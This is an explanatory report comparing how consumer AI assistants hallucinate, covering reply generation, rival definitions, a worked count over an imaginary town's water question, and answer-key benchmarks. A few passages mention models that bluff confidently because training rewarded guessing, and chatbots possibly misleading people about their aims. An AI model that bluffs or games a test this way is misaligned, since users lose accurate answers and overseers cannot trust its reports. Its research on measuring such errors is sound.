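# Hallucination in consumer AI assistants: definitions, comparisons between systems, and the evidence a ranking needs

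## How an assistant produces an answer, and what a comparison measures

Consumer AI assistants are programs that answer questions and carry out written tasks in ordinary language. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, Microsoft's Copilot, xAI's Grok, and Perplexity, from the company of the same name. ChatGPT had a billion weekly users in August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026). All of these assistants sometimes state falsehoods as fact, an error usually called hallucination. Researchers dispute the definition. Here the word means a false or unsupported statement presented as fact, unless the text names a source's narrower sense.

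Published answers to the question of which assistant hallucinates least contradict one another, partly because testers and readers use the same name for a model and an assistant. A model is the trained network that produces text. An assistant is the product people open on a phone or in a browser, which combines a model with the company's instructions, web search, memory of earlier conversations and the user's settings. For example, ChatGPT is an assistant that runs on the model GPT-6 Sol for some users and on other models for the rest.

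### From the question to the reply

Suppose a biotech researcher asks ChatGPT for the latest on cancer drugs that target CCR8, a protein on some immune cells. This example comes from OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT*.

The company's software first selects a model, largely according to what the researcher pays. The 7 October 2026 entry in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* assigns GPT-6 Sol to the paid plans and GPT-6 Luna to Free and Go, the cheapest tiers. An undated help page, OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, instead lists GPT-5.6 Luna for Free and Go. A researcher therefore could not have determined from OpenAI's documentation which model produced a free reply that autumn. Paying users can also choose how much "thinking" the model does, meaning how long it works on a problem before answering. When subscribers on the 200-dollar Pro plan use up their weekly allowance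 of GPT-6 Pro, ChatGPT automatically moves them to an older model.

A model's name can cover more than one version. In August 2026 OpenAI tuned GPT-5.6 Sol for everyday conversation and released the result only in ChatGPT's chat tab. Work and Codex, its products for office tasks and programming, kept the earlier version under the same name.

The selected model receives more than the researcher's question. The software first gives it a system prompt, which is a set of company instructions that users normally never see. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, Claude's apps use one at the start of every conversation. For its current models, Anthropic publishes one version, which covers some chats with web search off, but does not publish the versions for chats with search on. A company can change its assistant through these instructions without changing the model. In January 2026, according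 to OpenAI's *Model release notes*, a system prompt update gave GPT-5.2 Instant a more conversational default personality. The model's input can also include memory and location. If a user has told ChatGPT that they are vegan and live in San Francisco, it may turn a request for nearby restaurants into a search for vegan ones there, so two people who type the same words may trigger different searches.

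The model then either answers from what it learned in training or calls a search tool. For the CCR8 question, OpenAI describes a first query of "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and, after the results came back, a narrower one about a conference and CHS-114, an experimental drug. Microsoft says Copilot similarly writes a short query from the user's prompt and sends it to the search engine Bing. *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recorded the traffic behind 1,600 ChatGPT replies from GPT-5.5 Instant and found none in which the search query matched the user's question word for word. For questions in Chinese, about 70% of runs searched in English only. The average run returned about 23 main candidate pages and cited six or seven.

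Models differ widely in how often they search the web. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), Amani, Lee and colleagues gave the same 1,000 prompts to four models. GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 of them, DeepSeek-v4-flash for 584, Grok-4.3 for 766 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. Hidden instructions account for some of the spread. When the researchers gave OpenAI's o4-mini the search instructions written for GPT-5.3-chat, its searches fell from 634 to 478. That is still more than three times the figure for GPT-5.3-chat, so the model evidently matters more than the instructions.

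Searching more did not reliably improve answers. On a five-point scale of factuality, search raised GPT-5.3-chat's score from 2.81 to 3.50 on the prompts where it chose to search, and slightly lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's, from 3.41 to 3.29. The small drop deserves less weight than the large rise, because the automatic grader that gave these scores came within one point of human markers only 67–77% of the time. The effect of search also depends on the task. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance* (2026), search added 25 percentage points on average for three small models that had to look up entries in a published list of dangerous goods, a task that suits a search engine.

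The model writes its reply in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For the next position in the text, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The software then draws one token, a step called sampling, which *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes as a weighted random choice. That token is added to the text, and the process repeats until the reply is complete. A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the draw. If a token has score s and the temperature is T, its probability is proportional to e^(s/T). With only two candidates, scored 2 and 1, the higher-scoring one is drawn 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% of the time at 0.5. At zero, it should be drawn every time.

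Many published tests skip most of this route because researchers usually work through the API, the channel that lets developers' software query a model without the consumer app. The tester supplies the instructions, and the model has no search tool unless the tester switches one on. This makes large tests cheap and controlled, but Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) found in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* that the apps scored 3.4 percentage points lower on average than the matching API models. The two channels can also offer different models. In February 2026 OpenAI retired GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT but left them in the API, where testers could still measure them.

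### Why the same question gets different replies

Each draw constrains the ones after it. Once a reply contains the words "the most advanced of these drugs is", the model has to continue with a name, and the rest of the reply will be about whichever drug it names. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025), a philosophy paper, points out that this dependence on earlier draws lets a model give inconsistent answers to the same question on different occasions, with nothing in the context to explain the change. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives an example. Its researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of co-author Adam Tauman Kalai's doctoral dissertation and got three different titles, all wrong. When they asked for his birthday, they got three wrong dates.

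Replies to the same prompt can differ even with the temperature set to zero, which should make them identical. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order of a sum can change its result. Adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, but subtracting 10^20 from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server handles many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. The token scores for one person's reply therefore shift slightly with how busy the server is. When two tokens are almost tied, that shift can change which one is chosen, and the replies differ from that point on.

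Search adds a larger source of variation. Jiang and colleagues asked ChatGPT each of 80 questions 20 times between March and July 2026. With GPT-5.5 Instant, 44.5% of the pages found for a question appeared in only one of the 20 runs, and fewer than 8% appeared in 14 or more. Different pages often came from the same websites, so the material varied less than the page addresses. Still, two replies to the same question may draw on rather different material.

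Asking an assistant the same question again can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Wang and colleagues ran nine sets of test questions five times each through ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in the spring of 2026, in a fresh chat each time and without web search. Two runs of the same question were both right or both wrong 94.8% of the time, but most of the questions were easy for the systems. On a set of hard factual questions, agreement fell to about 81% for GPT-5.3 Instant and 90% for Claude Opus 4.6.

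### Why fluency is no guide to truth

The invented dissertation titles presumably read like real ones. Models become fluent during pretraining, when they learn to predict the next word in huge amounts of text. As OpenAI explains, none of that text is labeled true or false. Spelling and punctuation follow regular patterns, so a large model almost never gets them wrong, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern. If the training text mentions the birthday once or never, the model can still produce a correctly formatted date, because date formats do follow a pattern. Later training is supposed to remove invented details like this but only partly succeeds, and sampling has no step that checks each token against the facts.

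There is little good evidence that asking an assistant how sure it is will warn a user of a wrong answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) asked models to give their confidence in each of four answers to multiple-choice questions. Only one answer could be right, so the four figures should have added up to 100%. When each option was presented as the model's own answer, they added up to between roughly 198% and 315%, depending on how the researchers measured confidence. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models on one narrow task, judging the age of a text's author. For five of the six, stated confidence was either unrelated to correctness or tended to be higher when the model was wrong. The model that gave the most detailed account of its own mistakes was also the least accurate. Models may do better on ordinary factual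 questions, but an articulate explanation is not a reliable sign that an answer is correct.

Links are a better aid, provided someone opens them. OpenAI itself warns that ChatGPT's citations can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect.

### Answer keys and abstention

The most direct way to find out how often a system is wrong is to ask questions whose answers are already known. The set of reference answers is the answer key, and a person or another model marks each reply against it. A reply can be right or wrong, or it can be an abstention, in which the assistant declines to answer or says that it does not know. OpenAI published this breakdown in September 2025 for two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

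| Share of all questions | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |

Accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, is two points higher for o4-mini than for the other model. Its wrong-answer rate, the share of all questions answered incorrectly, is also much higher, because it guessed at nearly every question the other model left unanswered. A headline based only on accuracy would favor o4-mini, even though it gave almost three times as many false answers. Reporting only errors would hide that the other model left half the questions unanswered. Published "hallucination rates" are even harder to compare because studies divide by different totals.

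### Four things a comparison can measure

If two assistants answer the CCR8 question, the "better" answer could mean the one that is true, in that the drugs it names exist and have reached the stage of testing it gives. To judge this, a marker needs an answer key or enough knowledge to do without one, and keys can contain errors. In *Unstable Intelligence*, Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT whether 719 hypotheses from business journals were true or false and used the journals' findings as the key. They acknowledge that a published finding may be mistaken.

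A second test is whether the sources that a reply cites support it. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) applied this test to ChatGPT, Perplexity and Alibaba's Qwen Chat. The researchers ran the web apps as a user would, saved the replies and matched passages with the pages cited for them. A reply can be supported but false if it faithfully repeats an error from a bad web page, or true but unsupported if it links to an irrelevant one. Amani and colleagues also found cases where the assistant had retrieved a supporting page but not cited it.

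A comparison can also measure which reply readers prefer. In its August 2026 announcement, OpenAI compared replies from GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.6 Sol to a question about cycling across San Francisco without getting soaked. OpenAI judged the newer model's reply stronger because it answered the real question first, identified wind as the main issue and left out needless detail. Those are good reasons to prefer a reply, but they would hold even if the reply were wrong about the rain. OpenAI reported factual errors separately. In an internal test on financial, medical and legal prompts, replies with at least one error were 68% less common with GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5 Instant.

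Finally, consistency is whether an assistant gives the same answer each time it is asked the same question. An assistant can be consistent without being accurate, as a program that answered "true" to everything would be. Cicek and colleagues asked about every hypothesis ten times. In mid-2025, ChatGPT with GPT-5 mini was right all ten times on 72.9% of the hypotheses and wrong all ten times on 13.9%, where repeating the question would not have exposed the errors. ChatGPT also had a strong tendency to answer "true", and it was right only 16.4% of the time on hypotheses that the original research had failed to support.

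Someone who asks which assistant is the most accurate usually wants to know how often the product on their phone, on the plan they pay for, gives true answers to the questions they ask. The available evidence may instead come from testing a model through an API or from asking a panel of readers which answers they prefer. What evidence would justify the claim that assistant A is more accurate than assistant B?

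## What counts as a hallucination

Any claim that one assistant hallucinates less than another rests on a count of errors, and researchers disagree about which errors to count. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. A model receives a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a user asks where Holmes lives. The model answers that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address. Someone who studies summaries might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who studies factual questions might accept it because it is true. *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging* (February 2026) concludes that no precise and universally accepted definition exists.

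### How the word changed its meaning

Computer scientists first used "hallucination" for programs that filled in details their data did not contain, sometimes by design (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, 2024). By 2019, machine translation researchers were using the word for translations unrelated to the original sentence, and researchers working on automatic summaries adopted it soon afterwards. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) then extended it to any generated text that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content".

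Definitions that compare a reply with its source text are hard to apply to chatbots, because people who ask a chatbot a question often supply no source. Many authors began to treat general knowledge as the source instead. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes "factuality" hallucinations, which conflict with real-world facts or cannot be verified, from "faithfulness" hallucinations, which depart from the user's instructions, the supplied text or the reply's own logic. More recently, the term has come to cover actions as well as statements, such as an assistant's attempt to click a button that does not exist on the web page.

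### A plausible false statement

OpenAI uses the simplest definition of a hallucination, a plausible falsehood, so a spelling mistake doesn't count. The falsehood can be about the outside world, like the birthdays a model invented for Adam Kalai, or about the user's own words. When the researchers asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three instead of one in each of ten trials. OpenAI blames such errors partly on tests that reward guessing.

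This definition matches the harm that hallucinations cause. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) mentions lawyers who were fined $5,000 for submitting legal research with invented cases that they believed were real. The harm to them was the same whether the cases conflicted with the model's training data or with a page it had retrieved. The definition also works for any product, since a marker needs only the reply and the facts to apply it.

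However, the facts can be hard to get, and nobody has set a threshold for "plausible". Under this definition, a true statement with a worthless source also doesn't count as a hallucination. Merriam-Webster's broader definition is a "plausible but false or misleading response". The word "misleading" matters because a reply can mislead even when every sentence in it is true.

### Text that departs from its source

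Summarization researchers ask whether a summary stays within its source document. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) defines a summary as hallucinated if any part of it lacks support in the document. Paraphrases and safe inferences don't count as hallucinations.

They divide unsupported material into two kinds. An intrinsic hallucination misuses something in the document, and an extrinsic hallucination adds something that is not in it. One of their articles covers Zac Goldsmith's selection as the Conservative candidate for mayor of London. A system wrote "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan", which is intrinsic because the article mentions both Khan and the mayoralty but does not say that he had held the post. Another system renamed the candidate "Nigel Goldsmith", which is extrinsic.

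A third system added that the election was in 2016. This is correct, but the article does not give the year, so it is an extrinsic hallucination. The journalists' original one-sentence summary also included the year, so under the strict definition it contains a hallucination too. Maynez and colleagues call such cases "factual hallucinations" and consider them acceptable when they improve a summary, but admit that the field has no consensus on this.

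In practice, the allowance for unsupported but true statements covered few cases. Trained annotators checked summaries of 500 BBC articles and found hallucinations in more than 70% of the one-sentence summaries. Over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations, which add information not found in the article, were wrong. These figures describe systems from 2020 and can't be applied to today's assistants, but they explain why researchers at the time could reasonably treat unsupported statements as false. That assumption becomes less reliable as models get more accurate, because more of their unsupported statements are true.

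This approach lets a marker check a reply against a finite text without having to establish what is true about the world. It also suits a user who wants to know what a particular contract or article says. For an assistant with web search, the natural source to check against is the pages it retrieved or cited. The weakness is that a reply can be faithful to an unreliable page.

### Confabulation in three senses

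Some authors prefer the word "confabulation", which comes from neurology. Sergei Korsakoff described confabulation in patients with amnesia, and in 1901 Karl Bonhoeffer distinguished dream-like confabulations from those that fill an embarrassing gap in memory, according to *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation*. A modern clinical definition, from *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury*, is generating false memories without intending to deceive.

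*Stranger than Fiction* describes Henry, a patient whose frontal brain damage impaired his memory and who sincerely gave false answers about his life. He correctly said he was married with four children, but said he had been married for four months, when it had been 30 years. When someone asked how he could have four children after four months, he falsely said they were adopted.

Philosophers dispute whether a confabulation has to be false. In *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*, Bernecker (2017) argues that a made-up memory can happen to be right, and that its defining feature is the lack of a proper causal link to the past. The chatbot equivalent would be a lucky guess, which most tests would mark correct even though the user had no more reason to trust it than a wrong answer.

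The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted the term "confabulation" for its guidance on generative AI. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) defines confabulation as confidently stated but erroneous or false content that may mislead users. The definition also covers output that diverges from the prompt or other input, and output that contradicts earlier statements in the same conversation. This breadth suits risk management, since it includes everything that could lead a doctor or an official to act on bad information. But the definition is too loose for counting hallucinations, because "diverges" could mean anything from contradicting a document to adding a true detail.

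Farquhar and colleagues use the word much more narrowly, for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary. "Arbitrary" means that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random draw of tokens. For example, when they asked a model for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, it sometimes gave the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D, although the instructions were identical. They exclude errors that a model makes consistently because its training text contained a misconception, as well as systematic failures of reasoning and false statements made in pursuit of a reward. They argue that these have different causes and that putting them all in one category is unhelpful.

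An advantage of the narrow definition is that software can measure arbitrariness without knowing the right answer. The researchers sampled ten answers to a question and grouped those with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". They then computed the entropy of the groups, a standard measure of spread. The simplest version is −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of answers in each group. If all ten answers are G12C, the entropy is 0. If eight are G12C and two are G12D, it is 0.50, and an even split gives 0.69. Across 30 combinations of task and model, using models that are now obsolete, a randomly chosen wrong answer had higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one about 79% of the time.

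Grouping takes judgment. In one case the method put "1 October 1998" and "1998" in separate groups and treated the model as uncertain, though the difference probably did not matter. The definition also leaves out a lot, including the errors that ChatGPT repeated in all ten of Cicek and colleagues' runs, and this is a more serious problem for anyone comparing assistants.

### Objections to both words

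OpenAI concedes that hallucination in models differs fundamentally from the human perceptual experience. The psychiatrists Hatem, Simmons and Thornton (2023) argue in *A Call to Address AI "Hallucinations"* that the term can stigmatize people who actually hallucinate, and propose "AI misinformation" instead. Some commenters on NIST's guidance objected that "hallucination" and "fabrication" attribute human characteristics to software.

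"Confabulation" is open to much the same objection, since it also describes a human mind, but it fits the behavior better. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, published in June 2026, finds that patients and models fill gaps and keep a story coherent in similar ways. Unlike a patient, though, a model has no memory of lived events to lose. The word may also suggest that something unusual happens when a model gets a fact wrong, although the model produces true and false sentences by the same process.

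A more exact metaphor may help both researchers and the public understand the technology, as Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) expect in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, but it would not settle what to count. NIST and Farquhar's team both use "confabulation" and mean quite different things by it. Liu and colleagues think any attempt to ban "hallucination" is unrealistic, and they are probably right, given how widely people use the word.

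### Indifference to truth

Some philosophers reject both terms in favor of "bullshit", in Harry Frankfurt's sense. Frankfurt's bullshitter, unlike a liar trying to hide the truth, does not care whether what he says is true. They argue that a chatbot is indifferent to the truth whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it cannot intend to tell the truth. If it has something like intentions, they come from its design, and its designers built it to produce convincing text.

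Rocks and chatbots are both indifferent to truth, but "ChatGPT is bullshit" argues that chatbots can bullshit because, unlike rocks, they produce text that looks like sincere assertion. The paper calls this "soft" bullshit, which requires no intent to deceive. "Hard" bullshit misleads people about the speaker's aims. The paper suggests, more tentatively, that chatbots may produce this kind too, because companies design them to resemble someone with beliefs.

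On this view, a correct answer deserves the same caution as a wrong one. That is sound advice for a user who cannot check a reply, and it fits how sampling works. The claim about design is weaker now, because companies train models partly for accuracy. The same philosophers doubted that connecting chatbots to search engines or databases would help much. Amani and colleagues got mixed results with web search, which only partly support that doubt.

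Defining hallucination as indifference to truth does not work for comparing assistants. The definition describes how a system produces text, and all of the assistants do that in broadly the same way, so every sentence from every product would count as a hallucination.

### A faulty picture of the world

Liu and colleagues try to bring most of these definitions under one roof. They define hallucination as inaccurate internal modeling of the world that shows up in what the user sees. To apply this, a tester has to specify several things:

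- a reference world W, meaning whatever settles the truth for the task, such as a document, a database or the position on a chessboard;
- a view V, the part of W that the model could see;
- a conflict policy P, which determines which source wins when sources disagree;
- a truth function T, which labels each claim true, false or unknown under those choices.

A reply contains a hallucination if T labels at least one of its claims false. Suppose a model states that Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature for novels about alienation. Murakami writes about alienation, but the official records list Jon Fosse as the winner, so the reply contains a hallucination. In the Sherlock Holmes case, the two researchers chose different reference worlds.

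This definition explains how a model can improve on tests of summaries while getting worse on factual questions. It also separates hallucination from bad planning. An assistant that tries to click "Submit" when the page offers only "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel" is hallucinating, because it is wrong about what is on the page. If it sees the right buttons and picks the wrong one, it has made a planning error. Software can do the marking when the tester controls the whole world. *HalluWorld* (2026) applies the idea in artificial environments, including chess, where a program can check whether White can take the queen in one move.

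Many researchers would object that the main problem is confidence, and that a model that admitted its uncertainty would not hallucinate. Liu and colleagues respond by returning to the web page example. An assistant that is unaware of the button it needs can avoid a false statement by reporting that it is stuck, but the task still fails. This is a good reason to care about a model's picture of the world, but a weaker reason to define hallucination by it, since by their own account the assistant has not hallucinated.

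The test checks only a model's statements, although the definition concerns its beliefs. Liu and colleagues want to exclude cases in which a model "knows" it is uncertain and bluffs because its training rewarded confidence, but a bluff and a sincere mistake look the same in the text of a reply. For consumer assistants, the definition therefore in practice covers any claim that is false according to a stated reference. It is useful because it requires that reference to be stated, and for open questions the reference has to be bounded and dated, such as a snapshot of Wikipedia. Such a test measures agreement with the snapshot, which is close to accuracy only if the snapshot is good.

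### Errors that are not hallucinations

Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) want to separate hallucination from factual error in *HalluLens*, a set of tests from Meta. They define a hallucination as output inconsistent with the model's training data or with the input it received. Judging factual accuracy, by contrast, requires an outside authority on what is true.

This definition separates hallucination from factual error, as two examples about the Summer Olympics show. A model whose training data ended in September 2023 answers that the latest Games took place in Tokyo in 2021. That answer was wrong by December 2024, but it is not a hallucination because it agreed with the model's training data. In the second example, a user supplies a document stating that the 2024 Games took place on Mars and asks where they were held according to the document. The model answers "Paris", which is true but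 is a hallucination because it contradicts the document.

They argue mainly that the two problems need different fixes. Training a model to decline when it is unsure reduces hallucination but adds no knowledge, while giving it search results does add knowledge. A developer who counts the errors together cannot tell which fix is working. This is a strong argument for people who build models.

The case for defining hallucination by a model's training data is much weaker for people choosing an assistant. Someone whose assistant gives them last year's tax threshold pays the same penalty whatever the training data contained. The definition also excludes any statement that some part of the training data supports, which would seem to include a myth copied from a bad website. And outsiders cannot check the training data directly because most developers do not disclose their specific data sources,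 as NIST notes. Bang and colleagues get around this by assuming that leading models have trained on Wikipedia, and by asking about things that do not exist, such as an imaginary bookshop in Hong Kong.

Their scheme also redefines "extrinsic." Maynez's team used the term for material missing from the source document, but in this scheme it means material that conflicts with the training data. OpenAI uses it for material that contradicts either the training data or external reality. A published rate of "extrinsic hallucination" therefore means little unless the scheme is named.

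### Sorting errors by type

A taxonomy can distinguish several kinds of error without forcing a choice between them. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs* (Marín, first posted January 2026) describes three: unfaithfulness, in which the reply ignores the material provided; confabulation, in which the reply invents something, such as an institution or mechanism; and factual error, in which the reply gives the right kind of answer but gets the fact wrong, such as naming Sydney as the capital of Australia.

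Distinguishing types of hallucination helps predict which errors software can detect from the text alone. A program called an encoder represents each text as a direction in space, so that texts with similar wording and subject point in similar directions. The test for unfaithfulness divides the angle between the reply and the question by the angle between the reply and the document it was supposed to use. A result below 1 means that the reply is closer to the question than to the document. On 10,000 question-and-answer items, well-grounded replies averaged 1.18 and hallucinated ones 0.91. If the question is what the capital of Australia is, these angles can't separate the wrong answer, "Sydney", from the right one, "Canberra", because both have the same form and subject.

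These types depend on wording, though, and wording is a poor guide to where an error came from. For test material, Marín had a non-expert answer questions from memory. Asked about a Roth IRA, an American retirement account, this person made up a 15% withdrawal tax and compulsory payouts at 65. By origin, that answer is a clear confabulation. But it was close to the correct answer because it used financial vocabulary, so it would count as a factual error under the geometric definition.

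Other schemes classify hallucinations differently. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a review from November 2026, lists citation hallucinations as a separate type. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, use five types: contradicting facts, fabricating facts, departing from the supplied text, contradicting oneself and breaking an explicit instruction. Under the last type, a 120-word answer to a request for 100 words is a hallucination even if every word is true. They mark each type separately because one reply can contain several.

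### One reply, ten counts

Suppose a user asks whether the tap water is safe in Harrowick, an imaginary town. The assistant retrieves three web pages and replies in four sentences.

- "Harrowick has 41,000 residents." This was right in 2021, but the town now has 46,000. An old town profile among the retrieved pages still gives 41,000, and so does the training data.
- "A 2019 study by Hale and Brandt found the tap water safe." No such study exists.
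- "The water comes from Lake Orrin." This is true, and the training data confirms it, but the link leads to a boating club's page that does not mention the water supply. Neither do the other pages.
- "In the latest test, lead in the north of the town was below the legal limit." This is true and matches the water company's report, which the assistant retrieved. The same report found lead above the limit in the south.

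The names in the study change with every repeat run, while the other sentences stay the same. The table leaves out the clinical sense of confabulation, which concerns a person's memories.

| Definition | Old population figure | Invented study | True claim, irrelevant link | Omitted test result | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible falsehood (OpenAI) | Yes | Yes | No | No | 2 |
| False or misleading (Merriam-Webster) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 3 |
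| Not supported by the source (Maynez and colleagues) | No | Yes | Yes | No | 2 |
| Confabulation (NIST) | Yes | Yes | Arguable | No | 2 or 3 |
| Wrong and arbitrary (Farquhar and colleagues) | No | Yes | No | No | 1 |
| Indifference to truth | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 |
| False in the reference world, using current official records (Liu, Gangal and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | No | No | 2 |
| False in the reference world, using only the retrieved pages (Liu, Gangal and colleagues) | No | No | No | No | 0 |
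| At odds with training data or input (Bang and colleagues) | No | Yes | Arguable | No | 1 or 2 |
| Three types (Marín) | Factual error | Confabulation | Unfaithfulness | No | 3 |

The same four sentences contain between zero and four hallucinations, depending on what counts as one. The unified definition gives zero if the retrieved pages are the whole reference world. The population figure is then true because the old profile supports it. The pages neither confirm nor contradict the claims about the study and the lake, so those are "unknown" and don't count as hallucinations. If a tester added a rule that anything missing from the pages is false, the count would rise to two. The unified definition needs a rule like this to reproduce the summarization researchers' result.

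Two definitions can also give the same total for different errors. The first assistant's answer contains two hallucinations under OpenAI's definition and two under that of Maynez's team, but only the invented study counts under both. Suppose a rival assistant gives the current population, cites no study and makes three true statements that none of its retrieved pages supports. It has no hallucinations under OpenAI's definition, which covers plausible falsehoods, and three under that of Maynez's team, which covers unsupported statements. The rival therefore ranks higher under OpenAI's definition but lower under that of Maynez's team.

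### What to fix in writing before counting

The tester should first choose a definition that suits the purpose of the test. If the purpose is to find out which assistant gives true answers, it makes sense to count false statements and report unsupported ones separately. The tester then needs to name the reference and its date. The old population figure for Harrowick, for example, would be correct if the reference were the 2021 census. If the reference includes several sources, the tester must also specify which one prevails when they conflict, and whether a claim that none of them settles is counted as false, counted as unsupported or left out.

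The tester also has to decide how to divide a reply into claims. The sentence about the study could be one claim or four: that the study exists, that Hale and Brandt wrote it, that it dates from 2019 and that it found the water safe. If each sentence counts as one claim, two of the reply's four claims are false, or 50%. If the tester splits the study sentence into four, five of seven are false, or 71%. If the tester also treats a link as an implicit claim that the linked page supports the sentence, the boating club's page adds a falsehood to OpenAI's count.

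A definition of hallucination also needs a rule for hedged statements. "The water is probably safe" is hard to mark wrong, but "there is a 70% chance that the water is safe" can be tested over many questions by checking whether claims given a 70% chance turn out true about 70% of the time. Liu, Gangal and colleagues advise against treating "X is true" and "X is likely true" as the same claim. If graders ignored the difference, an assistant that called a false claim likely would get the same mark as one that stated it as fact.

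A method that checks only what a reply contains will miss omissions. To catch them, the tester has to list in advance the facts that an adequate answer must include, such as the failed lead test, or use a broader category, as public broadcasters did with "significant issues" in their audits of news answers. Finally, the rules must specify whether the rate is a share of sentences or of replies. The Harrowick reply scores 50% if the tester counts false sentences and 100% if the tester counts replies with at least one falsehood. The second method penalizes long replies, which have more chances to contain an error.

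## Tests with an answer key, and how they treat "I don't know"

The Harrowick reply was hard to score because it made several kinds of claim, and the tester had to choose a reference for each. Many testers avoid this problem by writing questions that have one short, settled answer. Every system then gets the same questions, so none can score well by drawing easier ones. Anyone with the answer key can repeat the marking and challenge an entry that looks wrong. Short answers are also quick to mark, so a test can include several thousand questions. Long replies take much longer. In *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), two postgraduate students took around ten hours to check about 120 claims from ten replies.

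### Short questions with one right answer

SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, set the pattern for these tests. It has 4,326 factual questions, such as which years the Mexican leader Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president. Its designers chose questions whose answers should not change, so that the answer key stays valid. The model answers in its own words.

The test is now too easy for systems that can search the web. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5 with thinking and web search switched on got 95.1% of the questions right, and that the test has an estimated error rate of about 3%. At that level, a higher score might only mean that more of a system's answers match the key's mistakes.

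AA-Omniscience, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, is a newer and harder test of the same type. It covers business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the current version, 1.1, has 3,000 questions, which each model answers once, without web search or other tools. The company keeps most of the questions private, which stops developers from training on them. It released version 1.1 in October 2026 and dropped questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on it than on the original.

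The grader can mark an answer correct, partial, incorrect or not attempted. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* turns these marks into three published figures, one of which is accuracy. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so a model that declines every question scores zero. The hallucination rate is

incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partial + not attempted).

That formula leaves out correct answers. It gives the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not answer correctly, not among all questions.

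### Marking a long reply claim by claim

Many people ask assistants for explanations or advice, and a one-line answer key can't grade those replies. FActScore, introduced by Min and colleagues in 2023, splits long replies into small claims and checks each one against a reference text, such as a Wikipedia article. The score is the share of claims that the text supports, so a sentence with one supported claim and one unsupported claim gets half credit.

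Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026), in *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, adapted this method to questions about British government services, such as benefits, tax and immigration. They collected 2,781 pages from gov.uk, the government's website, and had a language model write 22,066 questions in the style of posts on Reddit, each with an expected answer based on the page. Each question then goes through four steps:

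1. The model under test answers the question.
2. A small program decides whether the reply is an abstention. If so, the marking stops there.
3. Another model splits the reply into claims. The researchers have already split the expected answer into facts in the same way.
4. A grader model decides whether those facts support each claim.

Suppose the expected answer contains 10 facts and the reply makes 15 claims, 9 of them supported. Precision, the share of claims that are supported, is 9/15 or 60%. Recall, the share of the expected facts that the reply covers, is 9/10 or 90%. The final score is 2 × 0.6 × 0.9 ÷ (0.6 + 0.9) = 0.72. Unlike FActScore, this method lowers the score of a reply that leaves out expected facts.

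Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest average of the 11 models, 0.87, when the prompt included no sample answers. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 0.82, and GPT-5.2 averaged 0.81 on a smaller sample. Claude's replies were also the longest, averaging 16.6 more claims than the expected answer, compared with 5.4 more for Gemini.

Those extra claims cast doubt on the scores. An expected answer is about 500 characters long, enough for perhaps 15 facts. If a reply makes 32 claims and each fact can support only one of them, precision is at most 15/32 and the score cannot exceed 0.64. Claude's average score was far higher. Either several claims often restated the same fact, or the grader accepted plausible statements that went beyond the expected answer. The scores are a rough guide to whether a reply agrees with gov.uk, but they don't reliably measure how many false claims it makes.

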